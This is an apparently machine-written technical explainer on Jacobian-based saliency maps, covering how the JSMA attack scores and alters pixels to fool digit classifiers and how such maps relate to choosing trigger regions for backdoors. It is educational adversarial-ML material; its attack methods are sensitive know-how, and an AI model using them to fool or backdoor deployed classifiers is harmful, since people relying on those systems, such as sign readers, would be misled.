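# Jacobian-based saliency maps: crafting adversarial inputs and choosing sensitive image regions

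## Classifiers, gradients, and attacks before and after training

A Jacobian-based saliency map scores each input feature of a classifier by how strongly changing it would push the output towards a chosen class. In an image classifier, the features are the pixel values. The scores come from the Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of every class output with respect to every pixel, computed at a given image. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) introduced the map in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* to attack networks that are already trained. In their Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), the attacker repeatedly changes the highest-scoring pixels until the network assigns the image to the chosen class. On a network that reads handwritten digits, JSMA succeeded 97.10% of the time and altered 4.02% of the pixels on average.

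A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and triggers with a particular pattern in the input. Researchers who study backdoors later used the Jacobian score, or related measures, to choose where in an image to put that pattern and which parts of a network or dataset to exploit. An attacker crafting adversarial inputs can measure an existing model, but the model often does not exist yet when an attacker plans a backdoor.

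### Pixels, logits and probabilities

An image classifier is a function. For a greyscale image of *h* by *w* pixels, its input is a list of *hw* numbers between 0 and 1, and its output is a list of *m* numbers, one for each class. Papernot and colleagues used MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Its images measure 28 by 28 pixels, so their network has 784 inputs and ten outputs.

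Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the classifier as F(x) = softmax(Z(x)), where Z(x) is the logits, the raw class scores, which can take any value. The softmax function, the last step in the network, turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so every output lies between 0 and 1 and the outputs add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

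A partial derivative measures how fast one output changes when one input changes and everything else stays put. Take an "image" of two pixels, x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.5, and a classifier with two classes whose logits are plain weighted sums:

| Logit | Value at this image | Derivative with respect to x₁ | Derivative with respect to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat: 2 − x₁ + x₂ | 2.3 | −1 | +1 |
| Dog: 4x₁ + x₂ | 1.3 | +4 | +1 |

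The four derivatives on the right are the whole Jacobian of the logits. Softmax gives a probability of 0.73 for cat and 0.27 for dog, so the label is cat. Raising x₁ by 0.1 increases the dog logit by 0.4 and decreases the cat logit by 0.1, which brings the probability of dog to 0.38. The label flips once x₁ passes 0.4. Raising x₂ by 0.1 increases both logits by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. An attacker who looked only at the row for dog would mistake x₂ for a useful pixel, because the matching increase in the cat logit appears only in the row for cat.

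The Jacobian can also be computed from the softmax probabilities, where one class can gain only if others lose. Papernot and colleagues computed it before the softmax, because the softmax produced extreme derivative values and made their maps less accurate. Either choice seems to work. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attack methods, reports that the two versions favour slightly different pixels but both find images that fool the classifier.

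In the toy example the derivatives are constant because the logits are weighted sums. A deep network is nonlinear, so its derivatives differ from one image to the next. Papernot and colleagues show how sharply derivatives can vary, using a two-input network trained to compute the logical AND of its inputs, with inputs and outputs rounded to the nearest whole number. When the first input is 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raises the output from 0.11 to 0.95. Both input pairs round to (1, 0), so the correct answer is 0, but the output for the second pair rounds to 1. The derivative is very large in that narrow range and small when either input is near 0. A gradient (the list of partial derivatives of one output) therefore describes small changes around one input to one model. It can be misleading about large changes, other inputs, or a model with different weights.

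### Saliency maps as a way to look inside a network

Researchers displayed pixel gradients as images before anyone used them to choose pixels for JSMA. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank an image's pixels by their influence on the score of a given class. They trained a convolutional network, a type of image model that slides small filters across its input, on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. If a class score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight measures its pixel's importance. A deep network's class score is nonlinear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the score's partial derivatives with respect to the pixels.

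To make a saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues computed the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel of an image in one backward pass through the network, took the absolute values, and arranged them in the shape of the image. For colour images, they kept the largest of each pixel's three channel values. The maps tended to highlight the object, although the network had been trained only on labels, without object positions. To test this, they used the maps to seed a segmentation program and entered its output in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error was 46.4%, counting the top five predicted classes. The winning entry, which was trained on object positions, had an error of 29.9%, so the maps carry real but rough information about location.

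Simonyan and colleagues also read the derivative as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the class score most. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) describes how to adapt this map for an attack, in which the attacker computes the map for a class other than the true one and then raises the high-scoring pixels. The attacker needs the sign of the derivative, which a visualisation can discard, to know whether to brighten or darken a pixel. The score must also include the other classes, as x₂ illustrates above. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software library of attacks, similarly says that a high score marks a feature that helps move an input away from its source class and towards the target.

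*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) proposed a different kind of map, which backdoor research often also loosely calls a saliency map. The method also uses gradients of a class score, but it traces them back only to the final convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of feature maps, small grids in which each number measures how strongly one learned pattern is present at one place. Grad-CAM differentiates the class logit with respect to these grids and averages the derivatives over each grid, which gives one weight per pattern. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the results together, and sets negative totals to zero.

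The resulting map is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells for VGG and AlexNet, two widely used networks of the time. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues accepted the loss of detail because they wanted maps that tell classes apart. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, their method highlighted the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog", while refined pixel-gradient methods gave nearly the same picture for both. Their method also located objects somewhat better than Simonyan's maps did on the same network, with a top-1 localisation error of 56.51% against 61.12%.

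Each derivative in the Jacobian predicts how slightly brightening one pixel would change a class score. A Grad-CAM cell combines an averaged derivative with the strength of patterns already present in the image. An attacker can use it to choose a region, but not to work out which pixels inside that region to brighten or darken. A study that uses Grad-CAM to place a trigger therefore doesn't test the Jacobian score, even if both methods are described as saliency maps.

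### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which the attacker acts and by what the attacker controls. It distinguishes three cases that are relevant here.

| Attack | When the attacker acts | What the attacker can touch | Example |
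|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | After training | The input to a finished model | Brighten some pixels of a handwritten 0 so that the model outputs 7 |
| Poisoning | Before or during training | Some of the training data, at times the labels or the model itself | Slip wrongly labelled emails into the training set of a spam filter |
| Backdoor | During training and again at use | Training data or the training process, then the input | Teach a model that a stop sign with a sticker is a speed limit sign, then put the sticker on a real sign |

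A backdoor attack is usually a special case of poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Other poisoning attacks don't require control of the test data, and either degrade the model's overall performance or change its output on a few chosen inputs.

JSMA is an evasion attack. Papernot and colleagues assume the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, though not necessarily its training data, and they exclude tampering with training from their scope. The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to output, such as 7 in the table's first row.

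The Jacobian-based saliency map attack tries to change as few pixels as possible. This is measured by the L0 distance, the number of positions at which two images differ. Brightening 32 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit gives an L0 distance of 32, or a distortion of about 4%. Other attacks keep different distances small. Carlini and Wagner list the L2 distance, or ordinary straight-line distance, and the L∞ distance, the largest change to any single value. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 on all three measures. Lightening 100 pixels by 0.1 each gives the same L2 distance, but the L0 distance rises to 100 and the L∞ distance drops to 0.1. A change with a small L0 distance may therefore still leave a few glaring dots. Carlini and Wagner caution that no distance of this kind matches human perception perfectly.

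*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the reference point for backdoors. It considers a user who sends a network design to an outside company because training is expensive, and who accepts the trained network if it scores well on a private set of test images. The malicious trainer may add poisoned images, alter the learning rate or set weights by hand, but must keep the user's architecture and maintain accuracy on ordinary images. The pattern that activates the backdoor is called the trigger, and the pixels it occupies form the trigger mask. In one experiment the trigger was a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, and the backdoored networks lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean signs.

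The usual measure for all these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that get the output the attacker wanted. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 stickered stop signs as speed limit signs, the rate is 90%. For a backdoor, the rate means little without the accuracy on clean images, since a model that labeled every sign a speed limit sign would score 100%.

### Which model the attacker can differentiate

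An evasion attacker with full access to a model can compute its Jacobian at the image to be altered, and recompute it after each change. The only uncertainty is how far from that image the Jacobian stays accurate. An attacker without access to the weights can instead compute gradients on a surrogate model. For example, someone who can only send images to a commercial digit reader might train their own network on its answers, craft altered digits against that network, and submit them to the digit reader. This often works because images that fool one model tend to fool others. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that attributes the success of such transfers to how vulnerable the target itself is and how complex the surrogate is.

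A poisoner who can only supply data is at a disadvantage, because the victim's model has no final weights when the poisoned images go in, and so no Jacobian to compute. The poisoner can train a surrogate on similar data, which Vassilev and colleagues name as the most popular way to craft general-purpose poison with only partial knowledge. But the gap between surrogate and victim is wider than in evasion, because the victim's model has yet to come out of a training run the attacker does not control. The poison will also change that model's derivatives, since teaching a network to respond to a trigger means making it sensitive to the trigger's pixels. In addition, JSMA computes a new map for every image, whereas a fixed trigger has to work on thousands of images with different maps.

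The malicious trainer described by Gu and colleagues avoids part of this problem, because that attacker has the model throughout and can compute its gradients at any time. Yet their attack did not need gradients to choose the trigger. They contrast it with an earlier attack on stop signs, where the attacker faces an honestly trained network and has to create sticker patterns that make it fail. A backdoor attacker can choose the pattern freely, and a small "x" in the corner of a digit image was enough.

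That result makes it harder to show that saliency helps backdoor attacks. If training can attach a target class to a mark in an empty corner, a high success rate for a trigger in a sensitive spot does not show that the sensitivity helped. The same trigger has to do worse elsewhere, at the same size and with the same number of poisoned images. Fewer poisoned images might be enough in a spot where a clean model already reacts strongly. But the object's own features might equally have the most influence on the output there, making the trigger less effective.

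## How the saliency score is computed from the Jacobian

The Jacobian of a digit classifier with 784 input pixels and ten classes has 7,840 entries for each image. Once the attacker picks a target class, the adversarial saliency map reduces these entries to one score per pixel.

### The forward derivative

Papernot and colleagues call the Jacobian of a trained network its forward derivative. The entry for pixel *i* and class *j* is ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, the rate at which output *j* rises as pixel *i* brightens. The chain rule of calculus yields these entries one layer at a time. Layer *k* takes the list of values Hₖ₋₁ from the layer before it and computes

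Hₖ = f(WₖHₖ₋₁ + bₖ),

where Wₖ holds the layer's weights, bₖ its biases (constants added to each sum), and f is the activation function, a fixed curve that the layer applies to every weighted sum. If the attacker knows how fast the values in layer *k* − 1 change with pixel *i*, the rates for layer *k* follow:

∂Hₖ/∂xᵢ = f′(WₖHₖ₋₁ + bₖ) × (Wₖ ∂Hₖ₋₁/∂xᵢ).

The calculation starts at the input, where pixel *i* changes at rate 1 and every other pixel at rate 0, and runs through to the class outputs. Each neuron's rate is the weighted sum of the incoming rates, multiplied by the slope f′ of its activation function. An attacker who knows the architecture and weights can compute every term. The method requires differentiable activation functions, as ordinary training does, and a network without loops. Papernot and colleagues excluded recurrent networks, which have loops, from their study.

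Their two-input AND network is small enough to write out in full. Both inputs feed two hidden neurons, which feed a single output neuron. Each neuron applies the sigmoid φ, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Let u₁ and u₂ be the weights from input x₂ to the hidden neurons, and v₁ and v₂ the weights from the hidden neurons to the output. Then

∂F/∂x₂ = φ′(output sum) × [v₁ φ′(hidden sum 1) u₁ + v₂ φ′(hidden sum 2) u₂],

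with one term in the brackets for each path from x₂ to the output. The slope φ′ peaks at 0.25 in the middle of the S and shrinks towards zero at both flat ends. The derivative is therefore large only where the neurons sit near the middle of their curves. The jump in output seen earlier, from 0.11 to 0.95, amounts to an average slope of 14. An attacker starting near (1, 0), where the slope is small, would need a much bigger change. Papernot and colleagues take this as the main practical benefit of the forward derivative: it lets the attacker skip unpromising inputs.

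Training a network also uses derivatives. A training algorithm differentiates a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is, with respect to the weights, and then adjusts them. The forward derivative is the derivative of the class outputs with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed.

Earlier attacks had gone halfway, differentiating the loss with respect to the pixels. That gives one number per pixel, and the loss function dictates how the classes combine in it. The usual loss for a target class *t* is −log Fₜ, where Fₜ is the target's softmax probability. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, write out the derivative of log Fₜ in terms of the logits Z:

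∂log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σₖ≠ₜ Fₖ ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ.

The gradient of the loss weights each logit's derivative by an amount that depends on the current class probabilities. An attacker with the whole Jacobian has each of these derivatives separately and can combine them differently. Papernot and colleagues also compute derivatives forwards from the pixels, whereas training computes them backwards from the loss. The direction changes the amount of computation but not the values of the derivatives.

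### Scores for raising and lowering a pixel

Suppose the attacker wants class *t* and is considering whether to brighten pixel *i*. Let αᵢ be the derivative of the target's output with respect to that pixel, and βᵢ the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes' outputs. The score for raising the pixel is

S⁺ᵢ = 0 if αᵢ < 0 or βᵢ > 0, and otherwise αᵢ × |βᵢ|.

The condition on α excludes pixels that would lower the target's output, and the condition on β excludes those that would raise the combined output of the other classes. Both are necessary because the product of absolute values ignores sign. Without these conditions, a pixel with α = −3 and β = 4 would score 12, although brightening it lowers the target's output and raises the others' combined output. A derivative of zero needs no separate rule because it makes the product zero.

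In the cat-and-dog example, with dog as the target, pixel x₁ has α = 4 and β = −1 and scores 4. Pixel x₂ has α = 1 and β = 1 and scores 0. This is correct because raising x₂ doesn't change the probabilities.

Multiplying the two factors favours pixels that both raise the target output and lower the others over pixels that mainly do one. A pixel with α = 5 and β = −5 scores 25, and one with α = 9 and β = −1 scores 9, although both widen the gap between the target and the summed others by 10 per unit. Papernot and colleagues present the product as an easy way to compare pixels. They don't derive it as the best rule, and they mention that an attacker could define other maps from the same Jacobian.

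Darkening a pixel reverses the sign of every effect, so the score for lowering a pixel swaps the conditions:

S⁻ᵢ = 0 if αᵢ > 0 or βᵢ < 0, and otherwise |αᵢ| × βᵢ.

The pixel with α = −3 and β = 4 scores 12 on this map. Darkening it by one unit raises the target's output by 3 and lowers the sum of the other outputs by 4.

| Sign of α (target) | Sign of β (all others) | Score for raising | Score for lowering |
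|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | α × \|β\| | 0 |
| − | + | 0 | \|α\| × β |
| + | + | 0 | 0 |
| − | − | 0 | 0 |

When α and β share a sign, the pixel drops out of both maps, however large its influence on the target.

### Why the attack scores pairs

Very few single pixels pass both tests, according to Papernot and colleagues. In a digit classifier β adds up nine derivatives, and brightening one pixel can easily nudge several wrong digits upwards along with the target. Their solution is to score two pixels at once. For small changes, the effect of moving two pixels by the same amount is the sum of their separate effects, so the attacker adds the two α values and the two β values before applying the conditions. They give this example:

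| Pixels raised | α | β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ alone | 5 | 0.1 | 0, because the other classes rise |
| p₂ alone | −0.5 | −6 | 0, because the target falls |
| p₁ and p₂ together | 4.5 | −5.9 | 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55 |

On its own, p₁ scores zero because its β is slightly positive (0.1), even though it raises the target fifty times as fast as it raises the others. When the two are combined, p₂ lowers the other classes by much more than p₁ raises them, and p₁ offsets the small decrease that p₂ causes in the target. The pair therefore has a positive score, whereas adding the two individual scores would have given zero.

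The members of a larger group could compensate for one another in the same way, but the number of combinations grows quickly with group size, and Papernot and colleagues used only pairs. The members of a pair need not be neighbours.

### Logits or probabilities

The outputs in these formulas can be either the softmax probabilities or the logits, and the score behaves quite differently in the two cases.

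Because the softmax probabilities always add up to 1, their derivatives with respect to any one pixel add up to 0. Since α is the target's share of that sum and β is everything else,

α + β = 0, so β = −α, and the score α × |β| becomes α².

The condition on β is now redundant, because β is negative whenever α is positive. The score is α², and squaring preserves the order of positive numbers, so the map ranks pixels by how fast they raise the target's probability. In the cat-and-dog example, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 0.983 for the dog probability and −0.983 for the cat probability, so the score is 0.983² ≈ 0.966.

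*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* defines the saliency map with softmax probabilities, but says that pixels are scored in pairs because the condition on β rules out too many single pixels. That explanation works only for logits. Softmax probabilities sum to one, so every pixel that raises the target's probability also lowers the total for the other classes and meets the condition on β.

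Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, built a version of the attack that uses softmax outputs and found that choosing one pixel at a time did not reduce accuracy. They also replaced the product with the difference α − β, which they say worked slightly better. On probabilities the difference equals 2α, so it ranks the pixels that raise the target in the same order as α² does, and any improvement must have come from something else.

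Logits have no fixed total. As Papernot and colleagues point out, raising the target's logit doesn't force the others down, which is why their map checks both α and β. The two factors then carry separate information, but some of it has no bearing on the label. As x₂ showed, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Compare two invented pixels in a ten-class network:

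| Effect of brightening, per unit | α | β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target logit +1, each of the nine others −1 | 1 | −9 | 9 |
| Target logit +3, each of the nine others +1 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

Both pixels increase the target's lead over every other class by 2, so they have the same effect on the probabilities, but the logit map accepts only one of them.

The map can also accept a pixel that lowers the target's probability, because, as Combey and colleagues note, the conditions on the logits don't guarantee a rise. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.30, the current label 0.69 and a third class 0.01, and brightening a pixel changes their logits by +1, +2 and −5 per unit. Then α is 1 and β is 2 − 5 = −3, so the pixel scores 3. But the derivative of log Fₜ is 0.70 × 1 − (0.69 × 2 − 0.01 × 5) = −0.63, so the target's probability falls. The third class's steep drop makes β negative, even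 though that class has little probability and the current label's logit rises faster than the target's. Combey and colleagues fix this by weighting each of the other classes' derivatives by that class's probability.

Carlini and Wagner similarly criticize the map for giving equal weight to logit changes of equal size. A logit that rises from −100 to −90 still leaves its class with almost no probability, while a drop from 10 to 0 in the largest logit changes the output drastically. They were surprised that the attack worked on ordinary networks at all.

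Papernot and colleagues preferred the logits because the softmax step introduces extreme variations, but they did not report a comparison of the two versions. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner measured this variation for an attack objective that follows the target's softmax probability. The average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) around the original image and 2⁻¹ (one half) at the closest image that fooled the network. The target's logit, by contrast, changed almost linearly along the straight path between the two images, with a correlation above 0.9 on 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A logit derivative should therefore stay useful over longer steps than a softmax derivative.

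Tiny gradients, however, have little effect on how pixels rank within one image. The derivative of the target's probability Fₜ is Fₜ multiplied by the derivative of log Fₜ. All the pixels in an image share the same Fₜ, so a very small value shrinks every score without changing their order, unless the computer rounds the scores to zero. When the network is almost certain of its current label *s*, the derivative of log Fₜ is roughly ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − ∂Zₛ/∂xᵢ. The softmax map then depends almost entirely on the target and the current label, whereas the logit map gives all nine non-target digits equal weight.

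*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* reports that the softmax version changes far fewer features than the logit version. When increasing features on MNIST, the softmax version changed 17.9 pixels on average, compared with 52.0 for the logit version. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 15.5 and 42.2 features. Both versions always succeeded, though the averages cover only the easiest target class for each image. These results weaken the case for the original preference for logits, at least for networks whose logits are of ordinary size. If the logits are very large, the softmax derivatives vanish and the attack can't use them to rank features.

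Later papers disagree about which version Carlini and Wagner introduced. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* credits them with the logit version, while *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, credits them with the softmax version. The original experiments already used the layer before the softmax. Papernot's team told Carlini and Wagner that it had switched to softmax outputs when attacking networks protected by defensive distillation, a defence that enlarges the logits. A success rate for "JSMA" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which layer the experimenters differentiated.

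### What the score leaves out

The score describes a small change to one image, but in their main experiments Papernot and colleagues turned each chosen pixel fully white. The AND network illustrates the resulting error. If the weighted sum entering its output neuron changes at a steady rate as x₂ goes from 0.37 to 0.43, the output's slope at the starting point is about 8.2. A linear forecast then puts the final output at 0.60, but the actual value is 0.95. A change from 0 to 1 is more than sixteen times as large, so JSMA recomputes the map after each change. The formula also doesn't account for how far a pixel can still change. A pixel already at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, but this doesn't lower its score.

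Nor does a pixel have a single level of sensitivity, because both α and β depend on the target. Take an invented pixel whose derivatives for classes A, B and C are +3, +1 and −5:

| Target | α | β | Useful change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −4 | Raise | 12 |
| B | 1 | −2 | Raise | 2 |
| C | −5 | 4 | Lower | 20 |

A digit image therefore has nine maps for raising pixel values and nine for lowering them, one of each for every wrong digit. A pixel that is very useful for turning a 0 into a 7 may be useless for turning it into a 3.

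The formula doesn't use a pixel's position either. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way and rewired the network's first layer to match, each pixel would keep its score. Convolutional networks respond to local patterns, so neighbouring pixels may well have related scores, but the formula doesn't require it. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) report in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* that standard gradient maps often lack connectedness. According to *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025), attacks that minimise the number of changed pixels generally scatter their changes instead of forming coherent regions. Papernot and colleagues found that the summed squared difference between neighbouring pixels was always higher in their altered digits than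 in the originals, as one would expect from isolated bright dots.

The score also doesn't measure how visible a change is. A white dot in the empty background and a slightly thicker pen stroke can have the same score, but a person will notice the dot first. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) observe in *Structured Adversarial Attack* that an attack can become conspicuous by changing a few pixels too much as well as by changing too many. In colour images, JSMA treats the red, green and blue values of each pixel as separate features, so a high score may apply to only one of the three.

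### From pixel scores to a region

A backdoor trigger usually covers a patch, and the highest-scoring pixel need not lie in the most sensitive patch. The following grid of invented scores is an illustration, not a step in JSMA:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

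The highest-scoring single pixel is in the corner, with a score of 8. Regions can be ranked by sliding a 2 by 2 pixel window across the grid, one pixel at a time, and adding up the scores inside it. The corner window totals 8 + 4 = 12 and the central one totals 3 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 14, so the central window ranks higher. The windows must all be the same size, because extra pixels can raise a window's total but never lower it. For a colour image, the sum would include all three channels.

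Adding scores doesn't suit every trigger. If the attacker plans to brighten the entire patch by the same amount, it makes more sense to add up the α values and the β values first and then apply the formula, as JSMA does for pairs. If p₁ and p₂ from the earlier example were side by side, their scores would add up to 0, but applying the formula to their summed derivatives would give 26.55. If the trigger mixes bright and dark pixels, the attacker can choose a direction for each pixel, so it would make sense to add up the larger of S⁺ and S⁻ at each position. The most sensitive region therefore depends on the trigger's pattern as well as on the image and the target class.

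Xu and colleagues built image regions into the attack itself. They slide a square mask over the image to divide it into groups of pixels, 2 by 2 on MNIST and 13 by 13 on ImageNet, and search for a change that fools the network while penalising changes spread over many groups. When the attack made the network classify an image of an ostrich as a unicycle, the altered groups traced the shape of a unicycle frame.

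Heshmati and colleagues use overlapping windows for the same purpose. In the limit, their penalty counts a window in full as soon as one pixel in it changes. Changing every pixel in a few windows therefore adds less penalty than changing a single pixel in each of many, and because the windows overlap, the altered region can be anywhere in the image.

Xu and colleagues used the adversarial saliency map only afterwards, to check their attack. They marked the pixels that scored above a threshold, which they varied from the 30th to the 90th percentile, and calculated the fraction of the attack's strength that fell on those pixels. Their grouped attack did better on this measure than Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which spreads small changes across almost the whole image, but they concede that the improvement looks modest. They repeated the check on 500 ImageNet images with class activation maps,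 which are coarse importance maps in the same family as Grad-CAM, and the values were 0.77 for their attack and 0.65 for Carlini and Wagner's. Sensitive pixels and effective regions therefore overlap, although in this experiment the regions came from the penalty, without any use of the Jacobian score.

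## How the map is used to craft an adversarial image

The saliency score is reliable only for small changes, so JSMA changes two pixels at a time. After each change, the attacker computes a new map for the altered image, continuing until the network outputs the target class.

### The loop

The attacker starts with an image, a target class and the trained network, and sets two parameters. The maximum distortion, written Υ, limits the percentage of pixels that may change. The step, written θ, is the amount added to each chosen pixel, and is positive for brightening and negative for darkening. The search set, from which the attacker picks pixels, contains the whole image at first. Papernot and colleagues then repeat these steps:

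1. Compute the Jacobian at the current version of the image.
2. Score every pair of pixels in the search set for the target class, and pick the pair with the highest score.
3. Add θ to both pixels.
4. Remove a pixel from the search set if its value is now 0 or 1, the ends of the permitted range.
5. Check the network's label for the altered image. Stop if it is the target class, if the distortion limit allows no further round, or if the search set is empty. Otherwise go back to step 1.

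In the main experiments θ was +1, which sends a pixel straight to white whatever its previous value. The pixel then leaves the search set, so it can change only once, and each round uses up two pixels. The distortion limit therefore translates into a number of rounds:

maximum rounds = ⌊784 × Υ / (2 × 100)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Papernot and colleagues set Υ to 14.5%. Since 784 × 14.5 / 200 = 56.84, the attacker has 56 rounds and can change at most 112 pixels, which is exactly one seventh of the image, or 14.29%.

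With a smaller step, the same pixel can be selected again. At θ = 0.1, a black pixel needs ten rounds to become white. Papernot and colleagues chose +1 because smaller or negative steps increased the number of pixels they had to change. But smaller steps can reduce the overall size of the change, as *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* shows with a variant that picks the target class and the direction of change by itself. On MNIST, cutting the step from 1 to 0.1 and capping each pixel's total change at 0.5 raised the average number of altered pixels from 14.9 to 31.5. The L2 distance still fell from 3.04 to 1.71 because each pixel changed less.

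Papernot and colleagues describe JSMA as a best-first search without backtracking. In each round, the attacker takes the pixel pair that looks best, without considering how it will combine with later pairs, and never restores a pixel that turned out to be useless. This greedy search avoids trying huge numbers of pixel combinations, but it can change more pixels than necessary.

Suppose a network has two classes, and the target's logit trails the other by 4.5. The attacker can turn either of two invented pairs of black pixels white:

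| Pair | α | β | Score | Predicted gain on the other class | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −3 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

JSMA takes pair A because it has the higher score. The network's response flattens out as the pixels brighten, so the target gains only 2 and still trails by 2.5. In the next round the attacker adds pair B, which closes the gap. The attack has now changed four pixels, although changing pair B alone would have been enough. Recomputing the map after each round keeps the attacker from using outdated derivatives, but it doesn't undo a poor choice.

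Combey and colleagues found that JSMA often changes more pixels than it has to. They compared it on MNIST with two variants that weight the derivatives differently. On average, JSMA changed over 17 more pixels than a variant on images where the variant needed fewer changes, while the variants changed fewer than 10 extra pixels on images where JSMA needed fewer.

Implementations of JSMA differ in ways that affect results. The original search set includes pixels that are already white, which brightening can't change, while the CleverHans code excludes them from the start. CleverHans also drops a pixel after a single change, whatever the step size, so at θ = 0.1 no pixel can change by more than 0.1. The original loop could keep brightening the same pixel until it was white. When θ is negative, the CleverHans code subtracts it instead of adding it, which brightens the pixels that the map selected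 for darkening.

The original loop has no rule for stopping when every remaining pair fails the sign conditions. In the pseudocode of *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), another library of attacks and defences, the search then ends without finding a pair. The algorithm in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* stops when no pair meets the conditions.

### The 2015 experiments on handwritten digits

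Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. It had two convolutional layers, with 20 and 50 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, followed by a layer of 500 neurons and an output layer of ten. After training, it labelled 99.41% of the MNIST test digits correctly.

The first experiment used ten digits, one from each class, with no limit on distortion. Brightening pixels could make the network classify every digit as each of the nine others, and so could darkening them. When brightening, the easiest of the 90 cases required changing two pixels, or 0.26% of the image, and the hardest required changing 108, or 13.78%.

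The main experiment used 10,000 digits from each of MNIST's training, validation and test sets, with one attempt to move each digit into each of the nine wrong classes, or 270,000 attempts in total. With changes limited to 14.5% of the pixels and θ set to +1, 97.10% of attempts succeeded. The successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 pixels in 16 rounds. Including the failed attempts, which all reached the limit, raises the average to 4.44%.

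The success rate was almost the same on all three sets, at 97.05% for the training and test digits and 97.19% for the validation digits. JSMA therefore doesn't rely on digits that are unfamiliar to the network. About 7,800 attempts failed, and raising the distortion limit made few of them succeed. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports a fairly similar distortion from a rerun with the softmax version of the attack, which changed 34.8 pixels on average, or 4.4% of the image.

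Darkening pixels worked less well than brightening them. In 9,000 attempts with the map for lowering pixel values, Papernot and colleagues succeeded 64.7% of the time. They suggest that removing pixels also removes information the network needs to recognise the target. Average distortion among the successes was lower, at 3.62%, but this doesn't show that darkening is more efficient, because the average leaves out the third of attempts that failed, which were probably the harder ones.

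MNIST's black backgrounds may be a simpler reason. Brightening pixels lets an attacker draw new strokes anywhere, while darkening them can only thin or cut existing strokes. The choice of target also matters. When *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* counted only the easiest target for each digit and set no limit on rounds, darkening always succeeded and changed 16.9 pixels on average, compared with 17.9 for brightening. Darkening can therefore fool a digit classifier by changing few pixels, but it may not be able to reach every target class.

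Papernot and colleagues made all these attempts on one small network that sorted 784-pixel greyscale images into ten classes, with an attacker who could read every weight. They wrote that they had no reason to expect worse results on larger networks, but they didn't test any. Later researchers have tried the attack on larger images, and new versions, such as *FastJSMA*, were still appearing in 2025.

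The 97.10% success rate also doesn't measure how much the saliency score contributed. Papernot and colleagues didn't repeat the attack with randomly chosen pixels, or with pixels ranked by the target's derivative alone, under the same 112-pixel limit. They also didn't try choosing all the pixels from the first map. That comparison would be especially useful for judging backdoor research, where an attacker may use a single map to place a trigger.

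### Which digits are hard to leave or to reach

Success varied with both the original digit and the target. Papernot and colleagues broke down the 90,000 attempts on test digits by class pair, meaning an original class and a target class:

| | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the original class | 1, 7, 9 | 0, 2, 8 |
| Reaching the target class | 0, 8, 9 | 1, 7 |

Pairs with low success rates also tended to need more distortion when they succeeded. Attempts to reach class 1 had the lowest success rates and the highest distortion.

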